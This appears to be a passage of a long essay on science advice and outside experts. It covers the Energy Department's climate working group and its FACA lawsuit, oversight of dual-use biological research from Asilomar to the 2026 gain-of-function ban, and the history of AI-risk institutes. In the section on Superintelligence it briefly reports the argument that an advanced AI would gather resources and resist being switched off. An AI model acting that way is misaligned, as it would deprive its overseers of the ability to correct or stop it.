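The authors were also less separate from the EPA than McKitrick suggests. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration's Secret "Climate Working Group" Violated Federal Law* (2026) quotes an email of 19 April 2025 in which an Energy Department official told the authors that their "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to the EPA's endangerment determination. Five days later, Fisher told them the EPA would wait for their work and include it in its rulemaking. Spencer wrote that he hoped to provide enough "reasonable scientific doubt" to call the EPA's original decision into question.

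No official dictates a conclusion in these messages, and Wright wrote that he "exerted no control" over what the authors concluded. He had little need to, because their opinions were well known and, unlike most people who commission a report, he could guess roughly what they would write. Their later independence from him therefore did little to reassure anyone else.

Spencer made a better argument when he told Waldman that it would be hypocritical to criticise the report as a tool of government, since governments use IPCC assessments in the same way. A report's usefulness to a government is no evidence against it, and Cash and colleagues would count it as salience. But the IPCC has to satisfy governments that want opposite things, while the working group answered to one cabinet secretary. Spencer seems to have understood what this meant for the group's credibility. In another email quoted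 by DeSmog, he warned his colleagues that if votes or numbers of publications decided the matter, "we lose the science argument".

### Two outside groups and a law from 1972

According to The Wildlife Society in *Judge order creates obstacle for Trump's climate agenda*, Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act to prevent secret or biased outside influence on federal decisions while letting agencies use outside experts. The Act requires an agency that sets up an outside advisory committee to choose members with a fair balance of views, hold public meetings and open the committee's records. Smith (2026) reports in *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules* that the Climate Working Group met in secret at least 18 times.

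The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, two non-profit organisations, sued on 12 August 2025. They had to show that the law covered the group and that the department had not followed it, but they did not have to prove that the report was wrong.

The government's main defence was that the authors had only reviewed the literature, so the group fell under an exception for people who meet to exchange facts or information. On 17 September Judge William Young rejected this, writing that it "borders on sophistry" to call the report a mere review. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Secret Group That Wrote "Climate Science Report" is Not Exempt* (2025) also notes that he refused a preliminary injunction. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* explains that he refused it because the two organisations had already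 commented on the report and could still challenge any later rule that used it.

Wright had disbanded the group by then. The government told the court this on 4 September and argued that the case was therefore moot, but Young let it continue and in December ordered the department to hand over the group's records. On 30 January 2026 he declared that the law had applied to the group all along, according to the summary in the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. He found that disclosure had remedied the harm to the plaintiffs, and he dismissed the EPA from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken the law.

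McKitrick writes that the court ordered the group to suspend its work and set conditions that still prevent the five authors from publishing a revised report. The published case summaries mention no such order. He may mean that the five could not start again as an official committee without obeying the Act, which is true, but because of the Act itself rather than a court order. A balanced committee would have needed different members and would probably have written a different report.

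The lawsuit's main result was the release of records. The two organisations published a first selection in January and the full set, more than 100,000 pages, in March. The full set matters because selective quotation can mislead as easily as selective citation. DeSmog quoted McKitrick as wanting to hold readers' faces "in it until their limbs stop twitching", which sounds sinister. He explains that "it" was twelve pages of extracts from IPCC reports about extreme weather, and that he was grouchily arguing for keeping them in. Readers can now look for the email in the full set to check both accounts.

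Young also ordered the government to disclose the names of the employees who had reviewed the draft. Anonymity had probably made it easier for them to criticise their boss, so this openness may make future reviewers less candid.

The Act also has a large gap, because it applies only to committees that the government sets up or uses as its own. A private body like the Marshall Institute could write a report on its own initiative and brief the White House privately without balancing its membership or publishing its emails.

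### The repeal went ahead without the report

The EPA repealed the endangerment finding in February 2026. In a footnote to the final rule, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the agency states that it is not relying on the group's May draft or July report "for any aspect of this final action". It cites concerns that some commenters raised about the draft and its own conclusion that it has no authority to settle the scientific questions under this part of the Clean Air Act.

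The EPA's grounds for the repeal are mostly legal. It now reads "air pollution" in the relevant section as pollution that does harm through local or regional exposure, which excludes greenhouse gases. It also argues that Congress never clearly gave it the power to decide the country's response to climate change. Finally, it argues that regulating vehicles would be futile. It estimates that eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would reduce warming by only 0.013°C in 2050 and 0.037°C in 2100.

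Those figures come from climate models, whose reliability the working group had questioned. The EPA assumes for the purposes of the rule that the models are valid, and cites the National Academies' approval of them.

So the policy succeeded even though the report that had supported it failed. The order of events also suggests that the report did not cause the policy. President Trump asked for a review of the endangerment finding on 20 January 2025, and on 12 March, before Wright made his calls, the EPA announced that it would reconsider the finding. In April a member of the group circulated an essay, calling it a good explanation of why the administration might want to act "without a science paper".

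The report did affect which arguments the EPA could use. The agency's proposal had offered a scientific case as an alternative to the legal one, and Chemnick (2025), in *Why EPA might purge climate skepticism from its endangerment repeal*, found that this case relied almost entirely on the working group. Lawyers told her that the EPA could not substitute other scientific evidence without a new proposal and months of delay. Jeff Holmstead, who had run the agency's air office under George W. Bush, doubted that the agency could have answered all the comments on the science in time. We can't tell how much of the report's fate was due to poor science and how much to breaking the law, because both problems began when one official was allowed to choose five people who largely agreed with him.

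Environmental lawyers told DeSmog that giving up the scientific case weakened the EPA's legal position and might allow states and cities to regulate greenhouse gases themselves. But the legal case could also prove more durable, because a later administration could replace a scientific finding, while only Congress could restore the agency's power under that section if the courts accept the EPA's reading of the law.

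The discarded report still figures in the litigation. In July 2026 a coalition of states, cities and environmental groups asked the federal appeals court in Washington to pause their challenge to the repeal for 30 days so that the EPA would have to redo part of its analysis. Menton (2026) quotes their motion in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, though he considers its reasoning trivial. The challengers say the proposal's futility argument rested on the draft report, which the EPA then replaced with an analysis whose data and methods the public had never seen. In mid-August, Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) criticized the court for still not setting a timetable for arguments on the merits, six months after the case began.

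## Can biologists oversee the dangers of their own research?

A biologist who alters a dangerous virus could start the epidemic she hopes to prevent, whereas climate scientists do not cause the warming they measure. The people who understand this risk best usually work in the same field, and many of them depend on the same grants. The US government has nevertheless relied on biologists for most of the past fifty years to judge which experiments are too dangerous. Their committees had scientific standing and official access, so they were fully insider-led.

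### Asilomar and the uninvited public

In 1973 biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. The next year a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments until somebody had assessed the hazards, and researchers generally complied. Berg, Maxine Singer, David Baltimore and others then organised a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia describes the participants as leading biologists and lawyers, and The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* adds policymakers and journalists. Most of the roughly 140 participants were molecular biologists.

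The scientists at Asilomar had almost no data on the risks of their experiments, and nobody could learn how dangerous the experiments were without doing some. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, quotes the French biologist Philippe Kourilsky, who remembered the analysis as locked in "concentric circles of ignorance". By noon on 27 February, the scientists had agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to its estimated risk, and that a few kinds of experiment should wait.

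The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had already set up an advisory committee on recombinant DNA in October 1974, and it first met in San Francisco straight after the Asilomar conference. NIH issued guidelines based on the Asilomar principles in June 1976. A laboratory that ignored them could lose its NIH money, but they were voluntary for companies that took no federal money. Congress debated several bills that would have covered everyone, but passed none.

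Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium, although the decision affected everybody. The meeting's organisers had also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering genes off the agenda. That made agreement easier, but it meant that a meeting about safety didn't consider whether someone might cause harm deliberately.

Some members of the public soon got involved without being invited. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015), NIH published its guidelines on the day that the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated, televised debate on banning the research altogether. A ban would have stopped the work at Harvard and MIT. The council settled for a temporary halt and appointed a board of residents, who questioned scientists for months. In early 1977 the board recommended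 letting the work go ahead with somewhat stricter safeguards than NIH required. Cambridge is hardly a typical city, but its residents did not panic, and they reached nearly the same answer as the experts. The scientists at Asilomar would probably have lost little by inviting people like them.

NIH relaxed its rules over the following years as the feared dangers did not appear. Their absence is better evidence of low risk than the absence of a supervolcanic eruption, because laboratories around the world were doing the experiments every day. It is weaker evidence about research on viruses that could cause a pandemic, where one bad accident would outweigh thousands of safe experiments.

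### A board inside the agency that pays for the research

The anthrax letters of 2001 turned attention from accidents to deliberate misuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* traces the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to a committee led by Gerald Fink of MIT, which met from April 2002 to January 2003 and looked for ways to guard against bioterrorism without holding back science. The health department chartered the board in March 2004. Relias Media's *Advisory board tackles life sciences issues* reports that the health secretary named its first 24 members on 29 June 2005, one day before they first met.

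NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* sets out the board's charter. The board can only advise, and it deals mainly with "dual-use" research, meaning legitimate work that someone could misuse. The health secretary appoints up to 25 voting members, and non-voting officials from departments such as defence and homeland security sit with them. An NIH employee calls the meetings and approves every agenda. The board costs about $147,000 a year and also takes up a fifth of one employee's time.

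NIH is also the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, so the board gets its staff and agenda from the agency whose grants it may have to criticise. A body with double accountability could turn to a second principal if the first lost interest. Other scientists respected this board, but they had no authority to convene it.

### Twelve votes to six

In the autumn of 2011 the board examined two unpublished papers on how H5N1 bird flu might begin to spread between mammals. One came from Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin. NIH had funded both. In December the board advised withholding parts of each paper because it feared bioterrorism and an accidental release, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. NIH agreed, and the journals *Science* and *Nature* held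 the papers back.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions of the two papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The members voted 12 to 6 to communicate the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific review and revision. Both papers came out within three months.

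NIH attributed the reversal to new information: clearer manuscripts, the views of influenza specialists, unpublished epidemiological data and relevant security information. The government had also found no workable way to give the withheld details only to the researchers and health officials who needed them. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota and one of the six dissenters, complained in a letter to NIH, which soon leaked, that the agenda and speakers had been chosen to produce the result.

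Osterholm had lost the vote, so his complaint deserves some caution. But under the charter an NIH employee approves the agenda, and NIH had paid for the research under discussion. Someone who was not in the room cannot tell whether the members changed their minds because the evidence was better or because they heard mostly from one side. Osterholm's complaint would have been much harder to make if a second institution had chosen half the speakers.

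The board did not meet between November 2012 and 22 October 2014, and it lost eleven of its original members in that time. Osterholm received his notice on Sunday 13 July 2014, according to The Scientist's *Government Cracks Down on Biosecurity*, and said he did not know the reasons for the government's decisions.

The dismissals don't look much like punishment for the board's advice of 2011. Only six members had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, so at least five of the eleven dismissed had not. Original members had also served for about nine years, and the current charter limits terms to four. The board's two years without a meeting look worse than the dismissals. It had no power to convene itself, so it stopped giving advice when nobody called a meeting, and nobody had to overrule or abolish it.

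### The Cambridge Working Group

On 14 July 2014, the day after he was dismissed, Osterholm and 17 others issued a statement from a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The Cambridge Working Group included the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, the Nobel laureate Richard Roberts, and Tom Inglesby, who directed what is now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Another member, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, had served on the biosecurity board with Osterholm. The group had no official role, but it had plenty of scientific standing, and several members knew the officials concerned very well.

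They asked researchers to stop creating new potential pandemic pathogens until there was a quantitative, objective and credible assessment of the risks and benefits, and they suggested something like the Asilomar process as a start. Several hundred scientists eventually signed.

A rival group, Scientists for Science, appeared later that month. Its founders, who included Fouchier and Kawaoka, held that researchers could study dangerous pathogens safely, that existing rules were adequate and that public health needed the results. They had the most hands-on knowledge of the experiments and the most to lose from a halt, but neither fact settles who was right. Scientists clearly did not share one view, and because the two groups had similar standing, a government had to find some other basis for choosing between them.

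In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) announced that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax. On 1 July a worker found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. Ten days later the CDC disclosed that it had shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. The Cambridge group met after these laboratory accidents and began its statement with them.

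In October the White House paused new federal funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful, and asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily. It mentioned the recent accidents at federal laboratories but did not credit the Cambridge Working Group.

But the accidents alone don't explain the form of the decision. They involved the storage, inactivation and shipping of pathogens, and the obvious response was to check freezers and retrain staff, which the government also did. None of the three came from an experiment designed to make a virus more dangerous. In July, the Cambridge group publicly argued that if the best federal laboratories could lose track of smallpox, no laboratory should make new pandemic viruses without a risk assessment. The October policy closely matched the group's demand for a pause followed by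 an assessment.

Lipsitch and others had been making similar arguments since the bird flu papers, so officials could have reached the same policy without the July statement. Most likely, the accidents created the opportunity and the scientists proposed a specific way to use it. The group's influence hasn't been confirmed, though an official's testimony or an early draft of the announcement could do so.

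The biosecurity board had no part in the decision to pause. It held its first meeting in nearly two years only days after the announcement, when the White House wanted advice on what to do next.

### From a pause to a ban

The board's advice in 2016 was moderate. According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the board proposed extra oversight only for the small subset of the research that could produce pathogens both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans. The government largely followed this advice. The White House published guidance in January 2017, and in December the health department adopted a review process and lifted the pause.

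| Date | Decision | Who judged proposals |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Pause on new funding for some influenza, SARS and MERS research | White House and funding agencies |
| December 2017 | Pause lifted, extra review before funding | Health department reviewers |
| May 2024 | New policy joins the rules on misuse and on pandemic pathogens | Researchers and universities first, then the funding agency |
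| May 2025 | Executive order suspends funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research | NIH and other agencies, under White House guidance |
| July 2026 | Funding ban, with review of borderline cases | Researchers and universities first, then one government-wide body |

The reviews after 2017 were largely hidden from the public. In 2023 GAO asked the health department to publish more about who sat on its review panel and how they applied the criteria, but by December 2025 the department had not done so. Officials reported the number of higher-risk projects to other parts of government but not to the public, though some told GAO they would support releasing general information. The record on safety was otherwise decent. Federal departments had carried out 49 of the 58 recommendations on pathogen research that GAO made to them over a decade.

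Secrecy became damaging after the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people suspected that research of this kind had caused it, though others think the evidence points to animals. A department that funded the work and reviewed it in secret was badly placed to reassure anyone. GAO also found no broad agreement on how far the research had led directly to vaccines or treatments, which made its benefits difficult to defend.

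The board's last major advice, in March 2023, proposed a wider oversight framework. The government's 2024 policy drew on it and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order replacing the policy.

The order gave the White House science office 120 days, until early September 2025, to write a new policy. By then, biosafety advocates worried that the administration was retreating from its promise, according to Britschgi (2025) in the libertarian magazine Reason. But the suspension was already taking effect. In June, NIH had told researchers in its *Implementation Update* (2025) how it would terminate or suspend projects. According to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), 40 projects were still suspended more than a year later, and about half of them concerned tuberculosis, a treatable disease that spreads slowly.

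The U.S. government issued the new rules, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. They forbid federal funding for work that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or reviving an extinct one. The rules cover any biological agent, whereas earlier policies relied on lists of named pathogens.

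A scientist applying for money must state in writing whether the project fits the definition. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at her own institution analyses the risks, and a single "independent third-party review body" then makes a recommendation to the funding agency. The body's members will be officials and specialists in fields from microbiology to law enforcement. It may also audit up to a quarter of the projects that scientists declare to be of no concern. A researcher or university that fails to report dangerous work can lose federal life science funding for up to five years.

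So biologists still make the initial decision about whether an experiment is of a kind that politicians have forbidden. The definition of "potential" depends on what people with the relevant expertise would expect to happen. A virologist who thinks a result is possible but highly unlikely can declare her project safe. Her reviewers need comparable knowledge to contradict her, so even a government that distrusts biologists has to rely on them.

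Lipsitch, who had asked for tighter rules for more than a decade, told reporters that the policy could prove too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all infectious disease research. The microbiologists' society ASM objected that the broad categories would weaken the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead. Lipsitch's doubts about the wording are more telling than ASM's because, unlike ASM, he does not represent people who do this work.

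The review body was due by 18 October 2026. Guidance to universities was due by 17 November, although another passage gives departments until mid-January. Until both exist, the 2025 suspensions remain in force.

### What became of the biologists' committees

The July policy gives the biosecurity board no role. The board's charter, filed on 7 April 2024, was to expire after two years unless the health department renewed it, and NIH's page for the board shows no renewal. The page lists five voting members out of a possible 25, and no meeting after 21 November 2024. In *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Abrams (2026) did not find the board among the committees the department had terminated or marked as inactive. A law requires the board to exist, which may be why nobody has abolished it.

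Its last assignment was to advise on AI models that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The July policy assigns monitoring of this field to a group of officials convened by the White House. It also exempts purely computational research from the ban unless the research involves a foreign country or entity of concern.

In June 2025, the health department terminated the committee that had turned the Asilomar agreement into rules, to save money. The committee had changed its name and widened its remit in 2019. Abrams counts 75 of the department's 273 advisory committees closed that year, and the Union of Concerned Scientists counts 150 across the federal science agencies. Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026) reports that the White House called the committees "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective". NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace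 the 1976 guidelines as well, with a policy that covers all biohazards and cuts paperwork for low-risk research.

The closures were too widespread to blame the biologists' committees for their own decline. Committees on newborn screening and rural health also closed, and they had not offended virologists. The losses fit the prediction about dependence on a single principal. They also show how little protection a statute gives. Little remains of the biosecurity board except a web page, even though it has a stronger legal basis than the recombinant DNA committee had.

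### The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security

In 1998 the physician D. A. Henderson founded a centre at Johns Hopkins to study civilian defence against biological weapons. Few founders in any field of catastrophic risk have had more standing or better access to government. Henderson had led the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox, run the Johns Hopkins school of public health and worked in the White House science office.

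The centre became known for Dark Winter, an exercise it ran with three other organisations at Andrews Air Force Base on 22 and 23 June 2001. Former senior officials played the National Security Council during a simulated smallpox attack on the United States, with former senator Sam Nunn as president. They soon ran short of vaccine and argued over who had authority to close borders and impose quarantines. The organisers then briefed Congress and the administration.

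The September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters followed three months later, and in November the government ordered enough smallpox vaccine to cover every American. Henderson by then headed a new preparedness office in the health department. The government had already contracted for 40 million doses in 2000, and the anthrax letters were enough to make it worry about bioterrorism without a simulation, but Dark Winter probably helped officials to see vaccine supply as the urgent problem. Critics, among them the biological weapons specialist Milton Leitenberg, thought the designers had exaggerated the danger by assuming that each patient would infect ten others, far more than most historical outbreaks suggested.

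That criticism points to a weakness in using exercises as evidence. The players' decisions may be realistic, but the size of the catastrophe comes from the designers' assumptions. A former senator who has watched the vaccine run out in a simulation is unlikely to question the transmission rate the designers chose.

The centre moved to the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center in 2003 with most of its staff, who kept their offices in Baltimore, and returned to Johns Hopkins in 2017 under its present name. Inglesby, who had been there from the early years, became director in 2009 when his predecessor, Tara O'Toole, joined the Department of Homeland Security. He later advised the White House on COVID-19. People who leave for government, and sometimes come back, give the centre access to government that does not depend on a charter.

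The centre's money has come from foundations and government contracts. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation was an important early supporter. Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism and now called Coefficient Giving, gave $16 million in 2017 and $19.5 million in 2019. Because the centre doesn't depend on any one government department, its staff can criticise federal policy as bluntly as Gronvall did in 2026, when a member of the biosecurity board would have had to wait for someone to call a meeting. But a single foundation that gives this much could become as hard to replace as Congress was for the Office of Technology Assessment, though the centre has not yet had to look for a replacement.

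It has also been free to choose its questions. It is harder to judge whether it would publish a finding that embarrassed a main funder, because its work on preparedness rarely produces such findings.

### Arguing against one's own research

On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which did not yet exist. Many molecules in living things have a left-handed and a right-handed form, and life uses almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite forms. The scientists feared that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread with few natural enemies. They thought that nobody could build one for at least a decade. They wanted researchers not to create mirror life, and funders not to pay for it, unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe.

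The signatories included the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, and Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. Kotcher's readers reacted to the position a scientist took, and a position that requires a scientist to give up her own project is unusually hard to dismiss as self-interest. Relman and Inglesby also signed, ten years after the Cambridge Working Group.

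A technical report of about 300 pages accompanied the article, so other specialists could check the reasoning. The scientists did not ask for an end to research on individual mirror molecules, which may have medical uses. This exception is reasonable if, as they argue, the danger comes from organisms that reproduce. It also spared colleagues who study such molecules from any loss, and they far outnumber those working towards mirror organisms.

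Nineteen months later, a footnote in the July 2026 policy listed the creation of mirror organisms among the research that the federal government will not fund. The warning probably had some influence on the policy, because almost nobody outside the field had discussed a ban before it. But the administration was already writing a broad prohibition for other reasons and could easily add one more item. Huxiu notes that scientists still disagree about a ban at this stage.

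Biologists agreed far more easily about mirror life than about bird flu research, where Fouchier and Kawaoka had laboratories, staff and results to defend. In 2024 no mirror organism existed, and few careers depended on building one. The Asilomar conference also came early, when the recombinant DNA technique was about two years old. Scientists seem best able to restrain a line of research before many of them rely on it, though that is also when they know least about the danger.

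Voluntary agreements and funding conditions do not restrain biologists who refuse the agreement and do not want the funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) points out that no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties governs laboratory safety, apart from a programme for listed agents and toxins. A mirror bacterium would not be listed until someone had built it. According to a footnote in the July policy, stopping dangerous research by everyone in the United States, including those with private money, would take an act of Congress.

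## How did outsiders bring AI catastrophe into universities, and did their institutes last?

Unlike the biologists who argued over bird flu, the first organisation to work on the danger of advanced AI had no laboratories, grants or colleagues on official committees. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had left school early and taught himself, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, when he was 20, with two backers. At first he wanted to build a machine more intelligent than people as soon as possible. Within a few years he had decided that such a machine would probably kill everyone unless somebody first worked out how to give it safe goals. The charity took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013. It was outsider-led, because its founder had no standing among computer scientists and no route into government.

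### A charity with no university behind it

MIRI published essays online and, from 2006, ran a conference called the Singularity Summit. MIRI's audience was mostly programmers, students and technology investors. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009 and began funding work on AI risk. At the 2010 summit, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met the investor Peter Thiel, who invested in their new company, DeepMind. So a charity that warned about advanced AI helped start one of the leading AI companies. Somebody else would probably have financed Hassabis eventually, but MIRI clearly had little control over what people did with its ideas and contacts.

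MIRI also did mathematics. In 2016 its researchers published a method called logical induction, which assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Few established AI researchers followed this work, so donors found it hard to judge. Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, asked outside experts to read several of MIRI's papers in 2016. The experts were mostly unimpressed, and Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. A year later, after a machine learning researcher had highly praised logical induction, it gave $3.75 million over three years. This one favourable opinion seems to have strongly influenced the funder because it had so few opinions to rely on.

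### The reputational trap

Huw Price, a philosopher who held a chair at Cambridge, used the term "reputational trap" to describe how a subject can stay out of universities whatever its merits. The subject gets a bad name, perhaps because its first supporters made mistakes. Scholars then avoid it because their colleagues would think less of them for taking it seriously. That leaves the subject to people with no reputation to lose, whose presence confirms its bad name. If good evidence then appeared, hardly anyone qualified to judge it would read it.

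Price's example was cold fusion. In 1989, two chemists claimed to have produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature, but other laboratories failed to repeat the result, and the subject became a joke. Without arguing that cold fusion works, Price argued that when the stakes are enormous, even a small chance that the outcasts are right justifies some research, and that the trap prevents it. The same reasoning applies to warnings of catastrophe, because dismissing a true warning does far more harm than checking a false one.

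Any crank could make Price's argument. Scholars ignore most disreputable subjects for good reasons, and no university could investigate all of them. The argument therefore shows only that neglect is weak evidence against an idea. It provides no evidence for the idea and no way to choose among the many neglected claims with high stakes.

It does suggest that the first people to enter such a field will be those with little reputation to lose, like Yudkowsky, or those with so much that they can risk losing some. At a panel marking the tenth anniversary of the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Tallinn said that in 2011 the field had problems with funding, talent and reputation (CSER, 2021). Lalitha Sundaram, a synthetic biologist, told the same panel that the press was running articles about supermen saving the world in her first week at the centre. She worried that people would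 dismiss the work as "flakey doom-mongering", although the discussions inside were much more rigorous. Tallinn thought that having a centre with both "Cambridge University" and "existential risk" in its name had helped to change this.

### Three researchers at Oxford

The first of these institutes was Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Nick Bostrom came to Oxford in the early 2000s as a postdoctoral fellow in philosophy and heard that James Martin, a computing entrepreneur, planned to fund research on the future. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, the journalist Tom Ough (2025) reports a story that the university seated the two together at a dinner, though Bostrom can't remember which one. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it funded the institute for three years.

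Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist, was one of Bostrom's first recruits. In his history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), he recalls that it had only three salaried researchers besides the director, and that they felt strongly constrained to write "academically legible" papers. Members of other faculties sat on the hiring panels, so candidates also needed a record that those panels could understand. The first big project, funded by the European Union, was about the ethics of improving human abilities. The researchers delivered what the grant required and used the remaining time for the questions they cared about.

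Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and 5 books. Some of this work had little to do with catastrophe. A member complained at the time that a shortage of unrestricted money made the institute chase academic grants, and that private donors might then hold the less relevant work against it.

The ordinary papers still gave the institute some academic standing. In 2008 it held a conference on global catastrophic risks, with Yudkowsky among the speakers, and Oxford University Press published a book of essays on the subject. Bostrom and Yudkowsky then wrote a chapter together for a Cambridge handbook on AI. Yudkowsky's ideas had hardly changed since he put them on the internet, but philosophers could now cite an academic source for them. The theory of boundary organizations led to the prediction that outsiders who last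 will borrow standing from established institutions early, and the Oxford researchers did so.

After about 2010 the institute moved from human enhancement to AI. Its members began to publish at AI conferences. Sandberg writes that they did so partly because AI researchers doubted that AI safety had any real science in it. Some people who spent time at the institute later did work that the industry adopted. Ough names Jan Leike, who left and helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it. Leike did that work with colleagues at AI companies, so the institute deserves more credit for bringing him into the subject early than for the method itself.

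### A taxi in Copenhagen

In a taxi in Copenhagen in 2011, Tallinn told Price that he thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from cancer or heart disease. Price had a chair at Cambridge and knew how universities work, and Tallinn had money. They recruited the astronomer Martin Rees, who had published a book on threats to civilisation in 2003. The centre opened in 2012. Its founding executive director was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had managed the Oxford institute.

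This is a fairly clear case of influence by an outsider. Yudkowsky's essays persuaded Tallinn, and Tallinn's conversation with Price led to a research centre at Cambridge. However, Rees had reached his own conclusions about catastrophic risk long before he met Tallinn or Price, so Cambridge might well have set up a similar centre without them, though probably with less focus on AI.

The three founders wanted different things. According to CSER, one wanted a centre with strong links to the British government, another wanted to give the subject more impact in the world, and the third wanted deep academic research. Oxford's institute had a single founder, who pursued one vision and stayed in charge for 19 years.

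### What did *Superintelligence* change?

Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. He argued that a machine far more capable than people could pursue almost any goal, that most goals would give it reasons to gather resources and resist being switched off, and that people might get only one chance to set the goal correctly. The book became a bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject.

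Praise from famous readers is weak evidence that a book changed anything. Hassabis and Stuart Russell were both thinking about the issue before Bostrom's book came out. Hassabis spoke at the Oxford institute's first AI conference in January 2011, where the organisers handed round an early manuscript. Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, gave the keynote at another of the institute's conferences in September 2013. Google had also bought DeepMind in January 2014, after rapid progress in machine learning, so investors and journalists had reasons to be interested in powerful AI even without the book.

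Musk's money is easier to trace. He recommended the book publicly in August 2014. In January 2015 he attended a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about AI, held by the Future of Life Institute, another organisation Tallinn had co-founded. Many of those present signed an open letter in favour of research on making AI safe and beneficial, and within two weeks Musk had pledged $10 million for such research. That July the Future of Life Institute awarded about $7 million to 37 teams. Researchers at the Oxford institute received $1.8 million of this, according to Sandberg.

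The donor, dates and recipients are all known, so it is clear that the Puerto Rico conference led to the grants. The conference also gave AI researchers an occasion to support safety research alongside colleagues they respected, which is how one might expect a reputational trap to open. It is much less clear that the conference changed what they believed, because people who thought the subject was nonsense were unlikely to attend.

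Some effects were contrary to the authors' intentions. Ough suggests that Altman and other chief executives might have been less aware of the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. Nobody can measure this, but anyone who credits Bostrom's book with the safety research of its famous readers must also consider whether it encouraged the companies they built.

### The statement of 2023

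On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. The outsiders' central claim now had the support of some of the field's leading scientists.

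Outsiders most likely supplied much of the organisation and the argument for why a more capable machine might be dangerous. Progress in AI then probably gave established scientists a reason to use that argument. Hinton said he changed his mind because of what the newest language models could do. He had thought machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and he no longer did. Bengio described ChatGPT as a turning point. But neither had to invent the argument, because Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others had spent two decades working it out.

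In March, two months before the May statement, Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that the likely result of building superhuman AI was that everyone on Earth would die, and that governments should shut down all large training runs. When a reporter asked about this at a White House briefing, people in the room laughed. Nobody laughed at Hinton, and the technology had barely changed between March and May, which suggests that the signatories' standing made the difference. But Yudkowsky's demands were also far more drastic. He wanted governments to be willing to bomb data centres that broke an international ban, while the May statement asked for nothing specific.

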